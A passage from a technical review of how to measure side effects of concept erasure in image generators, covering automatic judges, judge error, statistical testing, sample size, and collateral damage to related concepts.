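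The CLIP score detects the loss of a main subject well. In *SHIFT*, erasing Snoopy cut the score by about half. It is much worse at counting objects, and it may miss a decline in quality. When *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) put images through five rounds of editing, the average CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2, while people's ratings of quality fell by 44 percent. For prompts that test knowledge of the world, *KnowVis* (2026) found that the correlation between CLIP scores and human labels ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, depending on the subject. A steady CLIP score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention did no harm.

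Other measures compare the treated model's picture with the base model's picture from the same prompt and seed. LPIPS compares the pictures' neural-network features at each position in several layers and adds up the squared differences, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. An older measure, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. These measures can detect changes in things the prompt doesn't mention, such as the background, but they can't show whether the changes make the picture worse.

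Image similarity measures also disagree with each other. Wei and colleagues compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of "a man" and "a woman", and calculated the gap between the two similarities. After ESD erased objects, the average gap rose from 0.005 to 0.014 when they used CLIP features, but fell from 0.051 to 0.050 when they used SSIM. They also tried DreamSim, which is designed to match human perception, but dropped it because its results were inconsistent with those of SSIM and CLIP. An evaluator who picks a measure after seeing the results could probably support either conclusion.

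### Classifiers and question-answering judges

Evaluators need a judge to decide whether each image still matches its prompt. They use the judge's answers to calculate preserve accuracy, the share of prompts for non-target concepts that still produce matching images.

The simplest automatic judge is an object classifier or detector, which recognises only a fixed list of things. *GenEval* (2023) uses a detector to check which objects appear, how many there are and where they are, and uses CLIP to check their colours. It agreed with human annotators on 83 percent of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88 percent. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 points higher than the CLIP score's.

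Those figures may not hold for newer generators, whose pictures differ from the ones used to test the judge. Kamath, Hu and Ghazvininejad (2025), who built a successor called GenEval 2, found that the gap between GenEval's scores and human scores grew as generators improved. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.5, a much newer model, rescored 227 images that the original GenEval judge had failed. It scored 190 of them (84 percent) as satisfying their prompts. The audit didn't include images that had passed, so it can't give the judge's overall error rate.

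Question-answering judges are more flexible. A language model turns "a black cat on a red sofa" into questions such as "Is there a cat?" and "Is the sofa red?", and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers them. Moon and colleagues used this method to check whether the rest of a scene still appeared when a prompt named the erased concept. VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), instead uses a single question about whether the picture shows the full description, and the probability of "yes" is the score. Separate questions make it easier to see what went wrong, and Kamath and colleagues argue that their scores are less likely to drift from human judgment as generators change.

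Recent tests suggest that these judges are good at recognising the main content of an image but worse at noticing visual defects. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared one judge with human labels on 500 images and found a correlation of 0.87, with weaker agreement on text inside pictures. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on whether an image fit its prompt, but it was too lenient about defects such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. An intervention that left every object in place but made the pictures uglier could therefore pass this kind of test.

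### What an average hides

Preserve accuracy is an average, so it can hide the loss of an entire concept. Suppose a test covers 100 concepts with equal numbers of prompts, and the base model gets every prompt right. If an intervention destroys one concept and leaves the other 99 alone, preserve accuracy falls from 100 to 99 percent. It would fall by the same amount if accuracy on every concept dropped by one percentage point. Hardly any user would notice the second change, but anyone who wanted the lost concept could no longer get it.

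The loss is even harder to see in an average CLIP score, because a concept's score doesn't fall to zero when the subject disappears. In *SHIFT*, Snoopy's score fell by 13.6 points. If one concept in 100 lost that much, the average would fall from 28 to about 27.86.

A general prompt set may not include a concept that the intervention damaged. The 30,000 captions that Moon and colleagues used for FID describe everyday scenes, so they probably contain few cartoon characters. When MACE erased characters such as Pikachu and Mario, the average FID against real photographs improved slightly, from 13.2 to 13.0. Yet after MACE erased Pikachu, only four of ten images for "a photo of banana" contained a banana, compared with eight for the base model. Ten images is a small sample, but the average FID showed no sign of this possible damage.

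Evaluators can avoid this by reporting each concept's score separately, along with the largest losses and the number of concepts whose scores fell by more than a threshold chosen in advance.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge's sensitivity is the share of images showing a concept that it correctly marks as showing it. Its false-positive rate is the share of images without the concept that it wrongly marks as having it. If $t$ is the true rate at which a model's images show the concept, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then the observed rate is

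$$o = t \times s + (1 - t) \times f$$

If the judge has the same error rates on both models' images, the observed difference between the models equals the true difference multiplied by $s - f$, the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. This makes side effects look smaller. Moon and colleagues tested two vision-language models on images in known artistic styles. For Expressionism, Qwen2.5-VL had a sensitivity of 57.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 10.5 percent, while InternVL2.5 had 92.2 and 9.2 percent. If an intervention reduced the true rate of Expressionist images by 20 points, the measured drop would be about 9 points with Qwen2.5-VL and about 17 with InternVL2.5. The better judge depends on the concept, since Qwen2.5-VL did better on Ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese print.

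If the judge's error rates differ between the two models' images, its scores can show a side effect that doesn't exist. Suppose 90 percent of each model's images show the requested object, such as a bus, and the judge's false-positive rate is 5 percent for both. But its sensitivity is 95 percent on the base model's images and only 90 percent on the treated model's, perhaps because the treated model draws buses in an unusual way that people still recognise.

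| | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 95% | 5% | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86.0% |
| Treated model | 90% | 90% | 5% | 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 81.5% |

The score drops by 4.5 points even though the treated model draws just as many buses as before. More images would only give a more precise estimate of this misleading drop, and using the same seeds wouldn't correct it. The intervention must have changed the images in some way, or the judge would treat them alike, but an evaluator would be wrong to report that the model lost the ability to draw buses.

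Wei and colleagues found signs that automatic judges are less accurate on images from erased models. They labelled the objects in a sample of images by hand and compared their labels with those from three judges. They scored each comparison by dividing the number of labels on both lists by the number on either, so a perfect match scores 1. If a person listed a dog and a bench and the judge listed only the dog, the score would be 0.5.

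| Judge | Base model's images | Erased models' images (average of three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.51 |

These drops are far larger than the five points in the invented example, but some of the difference may come from the prompts. The base model's pictures all came from prompts that named the object, while some of the erased models' pictures came from indirect descriptions, which may have produced more complicated scenes. The overlap score also mixes missed objects with false detections, so it can't be used directly in the formula. A cleaner test would use the same prompts for every model and report the two kinds of error separately.

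With those error rates, the evaluator can work backwards:

$$t = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

In the invented example this gives 90 percent for both models, and the false side effect disappears. Each model's error rates have to come from a hand-labelled sample of its own images. Error rates from the judge's original paper, or from the base model's images alone, would not remove the false side effect.

### Checking the judge

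Studies often use several judges as a precaution, and Saha and colleagues used four. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a second vision-language model from a different developer answers the same questions as the first, which makes disagreements easy to find. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.58 to 0.63 between two judges on 46 scientific figures. Judges that agree can still be wrong, though. All three judges that Wei and colleagues tested got worse on the erased models' images, and averaging scores doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share.

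The scoring model and the generator seem especially likely to make the same mistakes when they share components. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, and many evaluators also score its images with CLIP. If CLIP represents "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" almost identically, the generator may mix them up, and the mistake may barely lower the CLIP score. An intervention could therefore make such errors more common without changing the score much. Some erasure methods may also use CLIP to decide which concepts to protect, and a CLIP-based test would probably score those methods too highly.

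There is little direct evidence on this. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tested a related question, whether Google's Gemini favours Google's image generators. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the judge, the same three generators ranked highest, two from Google and one from OpenAI, but some lower-ranked generators changed places. This is fairly reassuring about large differences between products, although both judges used checklists that Gemini had written. It is less reassuring about a side effect of two or three points, which is much smaller than the gap of about five points between the top two generators.

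Researchers still use human ratings as the standard for testing automatic judges, although people disagree too. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), 12 people rated the same 30 images. The reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the average across all 12 was 0.98. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, each with reliability $r$, is $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. It gives about 0.91 for three raters, so most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few people. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a survey of earlier work, found that many human evaluations had problems with reliability and transparency, so papers should report how many people rated each image and what they were asked.

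The raters shouldn't know which model made an image, because someone who expects damage will find it more easily. The evaluator can shuffle the two models' images and remove file names and other clues. When raters compare images side by side, the treated model's image should appear on the left in half of the pairs. Order affects automatic judges as well. In *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026), six vision-language judges scored pairs of images in both orders, and the correlation between a judge's two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

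Since people can't rate every image, evaluators usually have them check a sample. *GenPuzzle* (2026) sends images to a person when the automatic judge marks them as uncertain. That catches difficult cases but misses confident mistakes, so part of the sample should be random and include both images the judge passed and images it failed. The sample also has to be large enough to detect differences in the judge's sensitivity between models. With 100 images from each model that truly show the object, the difference between the two estimated sensitivities has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect the drop from 95 to 90 percent that created the false side effect.

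## How much data does a finding need?

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison needs enough data, and the number of images can be a misleading measure of how much there is. An evaluator who makes 10 images for each of 100 prompts has 1,000 images, but they may hold little more information than 100 would. The result depends on which prompts the evaluator chose from the many that users might write, and on which images the seeds happened to produce. If the intervention involves training, the result also depends on the particular training run, since the same recipe could have produced many different models.

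The variance of the measured difference $D$ between the treated and base models is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) \approx \frac{\sigma_T^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}$$

Here $R$ is the number of times the developer trained each model, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $K$ is the number of seeds per prompt. $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between training runs, $\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect varies between prompts, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the paired difference varies between seeds for a single prompt. Adding seeds shrinks only the $\sigma^2$ term, adding prompts shrinks both the $\omega^2$ and $\sigma^2$ terms, and only adding training runs shrinks the $\sigma_T^2$ term.

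The prompt and seed terms follow *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to testing language models, where repeated answers to a question correspond to seeds. In one of its examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Beyond some number of answers, most of the remaining variation is between questions, so more answers hardly help.

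### Ten images from one prompt

Suppose a base model always draws what the prompt describes, and two interventions each lower its success rate to 95 percent. The first gives every image a 5 percent chance of failing, whatever the prompt. The second removes certain concepts, so that 5 percent of prompts always fail and the rest always work. An evaluator tests both interventions with 100 prompts and 10 seeds per prompt.

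For the first intervention, the 1,000 images are independent, and the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. For the second, all ten images from a prompt give the same result, so the sample is equivalent to only 100 independent images and the standard error is about 2.2 points. A formula that treats every image as independent would give 0.7 points in both cases.

Most interventions probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If $m$ is the number of images per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between paired differences from the same prompt, clustering multiplies the variance by

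$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

This factor is 1 for the first intervention and 10 for the second. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates the factor for nine pairs of closely ranked language models on an exam with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with so many questions per subject, that was enough to multiply the variance by 1.88. For one pair the factor was 31.5, because the gap between the two models came mainly from particular subjects. An erasure method that ruins a few concepts and leaves the rest intact would produce the same pattern.

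Whether a generated image is unsafe can depend heavily on the prompt. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on data filtered to remove unsafe images, then generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, most of them written to elicit unsafe content. No images were unsafe for 57 percent of the prompts, some but not all were unsafe for 40 percent, and all 16 were unsafe for 2 percent. The paper reports an overall unsafe rate of 15.58 percent, plus or minus 1.11 points, which is the margin for 4,096 independent images. Based on the published shares, a margin meant to cover other prompts of the same kind should be at least 2.5 points, so the 4,096 images provide no more information than about 800 independent ones.

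Evaluators can deal with this by resampling whole prompts, a form of bootstrapping. They draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each prompt drawn, they include all its images from both models. They calculate the difference between the models on the new set, repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. For the intervention that wipes out concepts, this gives a loss of about 1 to 10 points. Resampling individual images would give about 3.7 to 6.4, which is far too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters for this reason.

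A simpler method often works just as well. The evaluator averages the paired differences within each prompt and treats the averages as the data. If $d_i$ is the average for prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ the average over all prompts, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

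Prompts can also form clusters. The test by Saha and colleagues has 64 prompts for each of 79 objects, and an intervention that makes the model worse at drawing buses will probably affect most of the 64 bus prompts. To draw conclusions about objects in general, the evaluator should resample whole objects, keeping each object's prompts together. On three language tests with grouped questions, Miller found that accounting for the groups multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3.05. Evaluators can instead keep the 79 objects fixed and resample the prompts within each, but the result then applies only to those objects.

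Some statisticians instead fit a model that gives each cluster its own random shift. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this model uses a single variance for all clusters, which is only an approximation when some clusters are much more uniform than others. Concept erasure may well create such differences, so resampling seems safer.

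### One training run or several

Friedrich and colleagues measured how much results vary between training runs, using a 1.2-billion-parameter image model and two versions of a dataset of nearly 8 million images. A classifier judged 1.21 percent of the images in the original version unsafe and none in the filtered version. The researchers trained five models on each version, changing only the training seed, and generated 10,000 images from every model with each of five generation seeds. They then measured the share of generated images that the classifier judged unsafe. This share measures the intended effect of filtering rather than a side effect, but the same three kinds of randomness affect both.

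| | 1.21% unsafe training images | 0% unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output, training seed 42 | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Training seed 137 | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| Training seed 314 | 21.6% | 19.1% |
| Training seed 789 | 21.9% | 18.4% |
| Training seed 1331 | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Average of all 25 measurements | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| Standard deviation of the 25 | 0.65 points | 2.68 points |
| Share of variance from training seeds | 6.1% | 54.5% |
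| Share of variance from generation seeds | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Published 95% interval for the average | 21.5–22.1% | 16.7–18.8% |

The unfiltered models scored nearly the same, while the filtered ones differed by almost five points. A researcher who had trained only one model of each kind would have estimated the benefit of filtering at between 2.3 and 7.5 points, depending on the pair. Generating more images from that pair would have made the estimate more precise only for those two models. If a side-effect score varied as much between runs, a researcher could not establish a two-point side effect from one filtered and one unfiltered model.

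The published intervals match a calculation that treats the 25 measurements as independent, although they come from only five trained models. Treating each model's average as one observation widens the interval for the filtered models to about 15.3 to 20.1 percent. The interval for the unfiltered models becomes slightly narrower than the published one, at about 21.6 to 22.0 percent. The two intervals still don't overlap, so the conclusion that filtering reduced unsafe output still holds.

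The size of the variation is less certain. In both five-by-five matrices, the first row and the first column contain identical numbers, which may be a copying error. Without them, the filtered models still average about 15 to 19 percent. One filtered model's rate also ranges from 11.4 to 19.6 percent across generation seeds, although the standard error for 10,000 independent images would be only about 0.4 points. When Friedrich and colleagues later retrained the filtered model on other hardware with training seeds 42 and 137, the unsafe rates on a subset of 4,000 prompts were 15.62 and 15.60 percent. The matrices may therefore overstate how much training runs differ.

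*No Safe Dose* reports quality scores for one model per training set. The distance from real photographs (FID) was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. That may be right, but without repeated runs nobody can tell whether a difference of 0.2 is large for this model. Their 21 full-scale training runs took about 2,600 GPU-hours, or roughly 120 each, so a few repeats are feasible at this scale. They might not be for a commercial model. Repeating an erasure that takes an hour or two is much easier.

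### An exact test for yes-or-no outcomes

When each model makes one image per prompt and the judge answers yes or no, the standard tool is McNemar's exact test. It uses only the pairs on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose only the treated model fails on $b$ pairs and only the base model fails on $c$. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good, is

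$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

with a maximum of 1. In the invented comparison of 1,000 pairs used earlier, the treated model lost 71 pairs and gained 21, which gives a p-value below one in a million. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. The test assumes independent pairs, so an evaluator with several seeds per prompt should resample prompts instead.

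OpenAI used this test in its ChatGPT Images 2.5 system card to compare two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with ChatGPT Images 2.0. The comparison covers whole products, including their filters. Some of the results are below. An asterisk marks a significant difference from Images 2.0.

| Prompts and outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: safe image | 75.2% | 77.0%* | 79.4%* |
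| All: blocked | 23.1% | 21.9%* | 19.2%* |
| All: unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content: unsafe image shown | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate: blocked | 16.9% | 11.9%* | 10.1%* |
| Wrongdoing: unsafe image shown | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

For sexual content, Sunburst's rate of unsafe images was a quarter of Images 2.0's, but the difference was not significant. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but 193 is the smallest number that fits all the percentages for sexual content. With 193 prompts, 0.52 percent is one image and 2.07 percent is four. The p-value is lowest if Sunburst's one failure came from a prompt on which Images 2.0 also failed. The models' results then differ on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour, and the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. If the failures were all on different prompts, it is 0.375.

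These p-values were calculated from rounded percentages and assume 193 prompts; OpenAI did not publish them. A count of 386 also fits the percentages. In that case, the comparison would be two unsafe images against eight, and the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03. With 193 prompts, even a model that produced no unsafe images could not have shown a significant improvement. Eliminating all four unsafe images would give a p-value of 0.125, because significance requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

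All the prompts in the card were attempts to elicit violations, so the fall in blocks doesn't show whether the new system blocks fewer harmless requests.

### Testing many things at once

The full evaluation runs 60 tests, comparing two models with Images 2.0 on three outcomes, for all prompts together and for each of nine policy categories. If nothing had changed, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce up to three significant results on average. OpenAI states that it didn't adjust the p-values for this, so a single significant result in one category is weaker evidence than it seems. Twelve of the 60 results are significant, and chance alone probably doesn't explain all of them. However, the tests overlap heavily. For example, an increase in safe images usually comes with a decrease in blocks.

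The problem is worse for concept erasure, where evaluators look for damage across dozens of concepts. With 78 independent tests of unaffected concepts, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 98 percent chance of at least one false alarm. An evaluator who reports only the most damaged concept would nearly always report damage, even if the erasure caused none.

*evalci* offers two corrections and applies them to every comparison, even those a user might prefer to leave out. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms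 among significant results. It seems better for a first search through many concepts, if the evaluator then retests the suspicious ones with new prompts and seeds.

Stricter thresholds also miss more real damage. With 78 concepts and one image per prompt, Holm's method would require at least 12 losses and no gains to flag the most damaged concept, compared with six for an uncorrected test. Corrections protect against false claims of side effects, but not against a false claim that there are none.

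### When "no significant difference" proves little

OpenAI describes the cases where a new model did worse as minor regressions that are not statistically significant. For prompts about wrongdoing, the share of unsafe images shown rose from 2.45 percent to 3.27 percent with Flare. These percentages are consistent with six and eight images out of 245 prompts. If those failures came from different prompts, a 95 percent interval for the change would run from about −2.2 to +3.8 points. The data are compatible with both an improvement and an unsafe rate more than twice the old one.

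The news site Arab 48 reports in *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) that OpenAI tested the next release, ChatGPT Images 2.6, with 3,077 adversarial prompts. Unsafe images got through for 1.72 percent of the prompts with one model and 2.14 percent with the other, and OpenAI again reported no statistically significant overall difference, this time from version 2.5. The finding is more informative with that many prompts. Still, if both versions let through about 1.7 percent and failed on different prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.65 percentage points either way, so an increase of nearly a third in the rate could easily go undetected.

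A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. Small samples rarely do, so a careless developer could find no significant difference by testing very little. A non-inferiority test reverses the assumption. Before seeing any results, the evaluator states the largest acceptable loss, called the margin or tolerance. The test assumes that the loss is at least that large, and the intervention passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the loss must be below the tolerance.

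With a tolerance of 2 points of preserve accuracy, four invented studies would come out as follows.

| Measured loss (95% interval) | Significance test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (−0.3 to 1.3) | No significant difference | Passes |
| 0.5 points (−2.5 to 3.5) | No significant difference | Doesn't pass, too little data |
| 1.2 points (0.6 to 1.8) | Significant loss | Passes |
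| 4.0 points (2.8 to 5.2) | Significant loss | Doesn't pass, loss too large |

The significance test doesn't distinguish between the first two studies, though only the first gives much reason for confidence. The third study shows the opposite error. A large enough sample will make almost any loss statistically significant, even one users would never notice.

The tolerance is a judgment about how much damage is acceptable, and it can't be derived from statistics. Someone who chooses it after seeing the results can always choose one that the model passes. A 2-point tolerance on average accuracy would permit the complete loss of one concept in 100, so an evaluator who cares about individual concepts needs a separate tolerance for each.

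### A worked sample size

How many prompts would the first of those studies need? Assume that both models really succeed on 90 percent of harmless prompts and disagree on 7.2 percent of pairs, the rate implied by a correlation of 0.6 between paired outcomes. The variance of the paired difference is then 0.072. Suppose that 0.012 of this comes from the prompts, because the intervention helps on some and hurts on others, and 0.060 comes from the seeds. Adapting the sample-size formula that Miller gives for paired comparisons,

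$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 95 percent interval, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of passing if the true loss is zero. $\delta$ is the distance between the tolerance and the true loss, which is 0.02 here. Miller's formula has a separate seed term for each model, but this version combines them because the two models share seeds.

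| Seeds per prompt | Prompts needed | Images per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,413 | 1,413 |
| 4 | 530 | 2,120 |
| 10 | 354 | 3,540 |

If prompts are easy to write, generating one image for each of 1,413 prompts requires the fewest images. If good prompts are scarce, using more seeds per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but never below about 236. The evaluator can estimate the two variances from a small pilot study with several seeds per prompt.

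If the treated model is truly 1 point worse, that halves the distance to the tolerance, so the study needs four times as much data, or about 5,650 prompts with one seed each. Setting a separate tolerance for each concept also takes a lot of data. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that none of 78 unharmed concepts lost more than 10 points, an evaluator would need about 160 pairs per concept, or roughly 12,500 in total, assuming the same variance and one image per prompt. The evaluator does not need to correct for multiple comparisons, because the claim holds only if every concept passes its test.

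All these figures describe one treated model. To make a claim about an erasure method, the evaluator has to repeat the erasure as well. If the true loss averaged zero but varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, showing that the average loss was below 2 points would take at least eight runs, even with unlimited images from each.

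## How far does erasing one concept damage related ones?

Erasing "cup" from Stable Diffusion also makes the model much worse at drawing wine glasses. In tests by Saha and colleagues, the share of wine-glass prompts that produced a wine glass fell from about 91 percent to between 41 and 48 percent, depending on the erasure method. Other researchers have found similar losses for tigers after erasing "cat" and for Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. These researchers agree that erasing a concept damages closely related ones, but their results differ on how far the damage extends.

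### Why erasure spreads

A model doesn't keep cats in one set of weights and tigers in another. The same cross-attention weights process every word of every prompt, so an edit that changes the effect of "cat" also changes the effect of other words. The simplest erasure methods make it possible to calculate by how much. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the objective of an early one called TIME, which for a single target is

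$$\min_{W'}\; \|W'c - v\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of cross-attention weights, $W'$ the edited matrix, $c$ the text encoder's vector for the target, and $v$ the output that the developer wants instead, usually the one for a harmless substitute. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, and from it the change in output for any other word $x$:

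$$W'x - Wx = \frac{c \cdot x}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}\,(v - Wc)$$

The fraction depends on how closely the two words' vectors align. Text encoders give related words similar vectors, so related words move most. Suppose, for illustration, that all vectors have length 1, the penalty is tiny, and "cat" and "tiger" have a similarity of 0.7. Then the output for "tiger" moves in the same direction as the output for "cat", and 70 percent as far. The remaining factor, $v - Wc$, is the difference between the target's replacement output and its old one, so a more distant replacement does more damage. Real prompts contain several words and pass through many layers, so the formula is only a rough guide.

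Methods that calculate the new weights directly, as TIME does, are called closed-form edits. The best known is Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which takes about four seconds on a data-centre chip. It adds a term that holds a list of named concepts, the retain set, in place. In the formula, protecting one related concept doesn't necessarily protect the others. Suppose "cat" is erased, and "cat", "tiger" and "lynx" all have pairwise similarities of 0.7. Fully protecting "tiger" then reduces the movement of "lynx" from 70 to 41 percent. But if "tiger" and "lynx" had a similarity of only 0.3, protecting "tiger" would increase the movement of "lynx" to 96 percent, because steering the edit away from "tiger" would shift it toward "lynx".

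No simple formula predicts the side effects of fine-tuning methods such as Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), but the cause is probably similar. Training changes weights that many concepts share, and the usual safeguard only preserves the output for a neutral prompt, which does little to protect related concepts such as tigers.

AdvUnlearn, an adversarial training method, alternates between finding prompts that still produce the erased concept and training the model against them. This makes the erasure harder to evade, but it also widens the range of text that the model learns to treat as the target. For example, training against "a wild cat with pointed ears" could also affect images of lynxes. AdvUnlearn tries to limit the damage with a retain set of general prompts. Some newer methods also use pictures of the target. *Beyond Text Prompts*, a 2026 paper on one such method, warns that this can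 suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tested the idea that shared features cause the damage. They started from AdaVD, a method that does not change the model's weights but removes the part of each cross-attention signal that points in the target's direction. Snoopy's direction presumably includes features of cartoons in general, so removing all of it should also damage Mickey Mouse. Their method, CARE, gives less weight to whatever the target shares with a small set of concepts to be kept. The table uses FID to show how much the pictures of five other concepts changed after each method erased Snoopy. The comparison is presumably with the base model's pictures.

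| Method | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation (fine-tuning) | 38.4 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| SPM (small trained adapter) | 33.1 | 34.7 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| MACE (closed-form edit plus training) | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| Negative prompting (steering) | 59.6 | 78.7 | 52.4 | 67.5 | 55.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (steering) | 48.1 | 55.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
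| AdaVD | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

The cartoon characters changed more than the dog and the legislator under the three trained methods, but not consistently under the two steering methods, which suggests the pattern depends partly on the type of intervention. CARE reduced AdaVD's figures by 12 to 23 percent while erasing Snoopy slightly better. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the dog and the legislator benefited about as much as the characters. Upman and colleagues also copied the other methods' results from an earlier paper, so small differences in setup could account for some of the gain.

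### Erasing "cat" and testing tigers

The broadest test of different kinds of relatives is EraseBench, which Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. The benchmark has over 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relation:

- Objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers
- Artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- Members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppies (the paper calls this relation "subset-superset")
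- Things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon or a lock and key

The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten images from each prompt with different seeds. CLIP then classified the images. "Efficacy" is the share of prompts for the target that still produce it, and "generality" is the same share for paraphrases such as "kitten", so lower is better for both. "Sensitivity" is the share of images that still show the right thing when the prompt names a related concept, so higher is better. (This has nothing to do with a judge's sensitivity.)

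| | Target object (efficacy) | Its paraphrases (generality) | Similar objects (sensitivity) | Similar artists (sensitivity) | Paired objects (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
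| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Accuracy on similar objects fell from 85.0 percent to between 64.3 and 82.7 percent, depending on the erasure method. UCE did the least damage, and its loss of 2.3 points may be due to chance, since the paper gives margins of 3 to 4 points for both figures. But the target still appeared in 42 percent of images after erasure with UCE. A method that erased nothing would have no side effects, so a fair comparison would first adjust the methods until they removed the target equally well.

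Stronger erasure doesn't always do more damage to related concepts. Receler, which also trains against adversarial prompts, removed far more paraphrases than ESD did, with almost the same accuracy on similar objects. But accuracy on similar artists fell by 46 points with Receler and 42 with AdvUnlearn, compared with 29 for ESD. Receler's accuracy on members of the same category fell from 92.1 to 36.7 percent.

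Losses for some individual concepts were even larger than the averages. After Receler erased "cat", the share of prompts that gave the right animal fell from the base model's 100 percent to 27 percent for tigers, from 84 to 15 percent for panthers and from 94 to 12 percent for lynxes. With AdvUnlearn, 99 percent of tiger prompts still gave a tiger. "House" and "hot air balloon" stayed at 100 percent with every method. Amara and colleagues conclude that erasure has little or no effect on unrelated concepts, but two objects that the base model always gets right are a weak test of that claim.

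Some of the classifier's results are odd. After UCE erased "seal", the share of images labelled as seals rose from 53 to 74 percent. The base model, with nothing erased, scored 37 percent on "goat" but 98 percent on "Nubian goat". CLIP assigns each image one label from a list, so it may have labelled many ordinary goats as particular breeds. If so, a score could change because the model draws a different breed, even if it can still draw goats.

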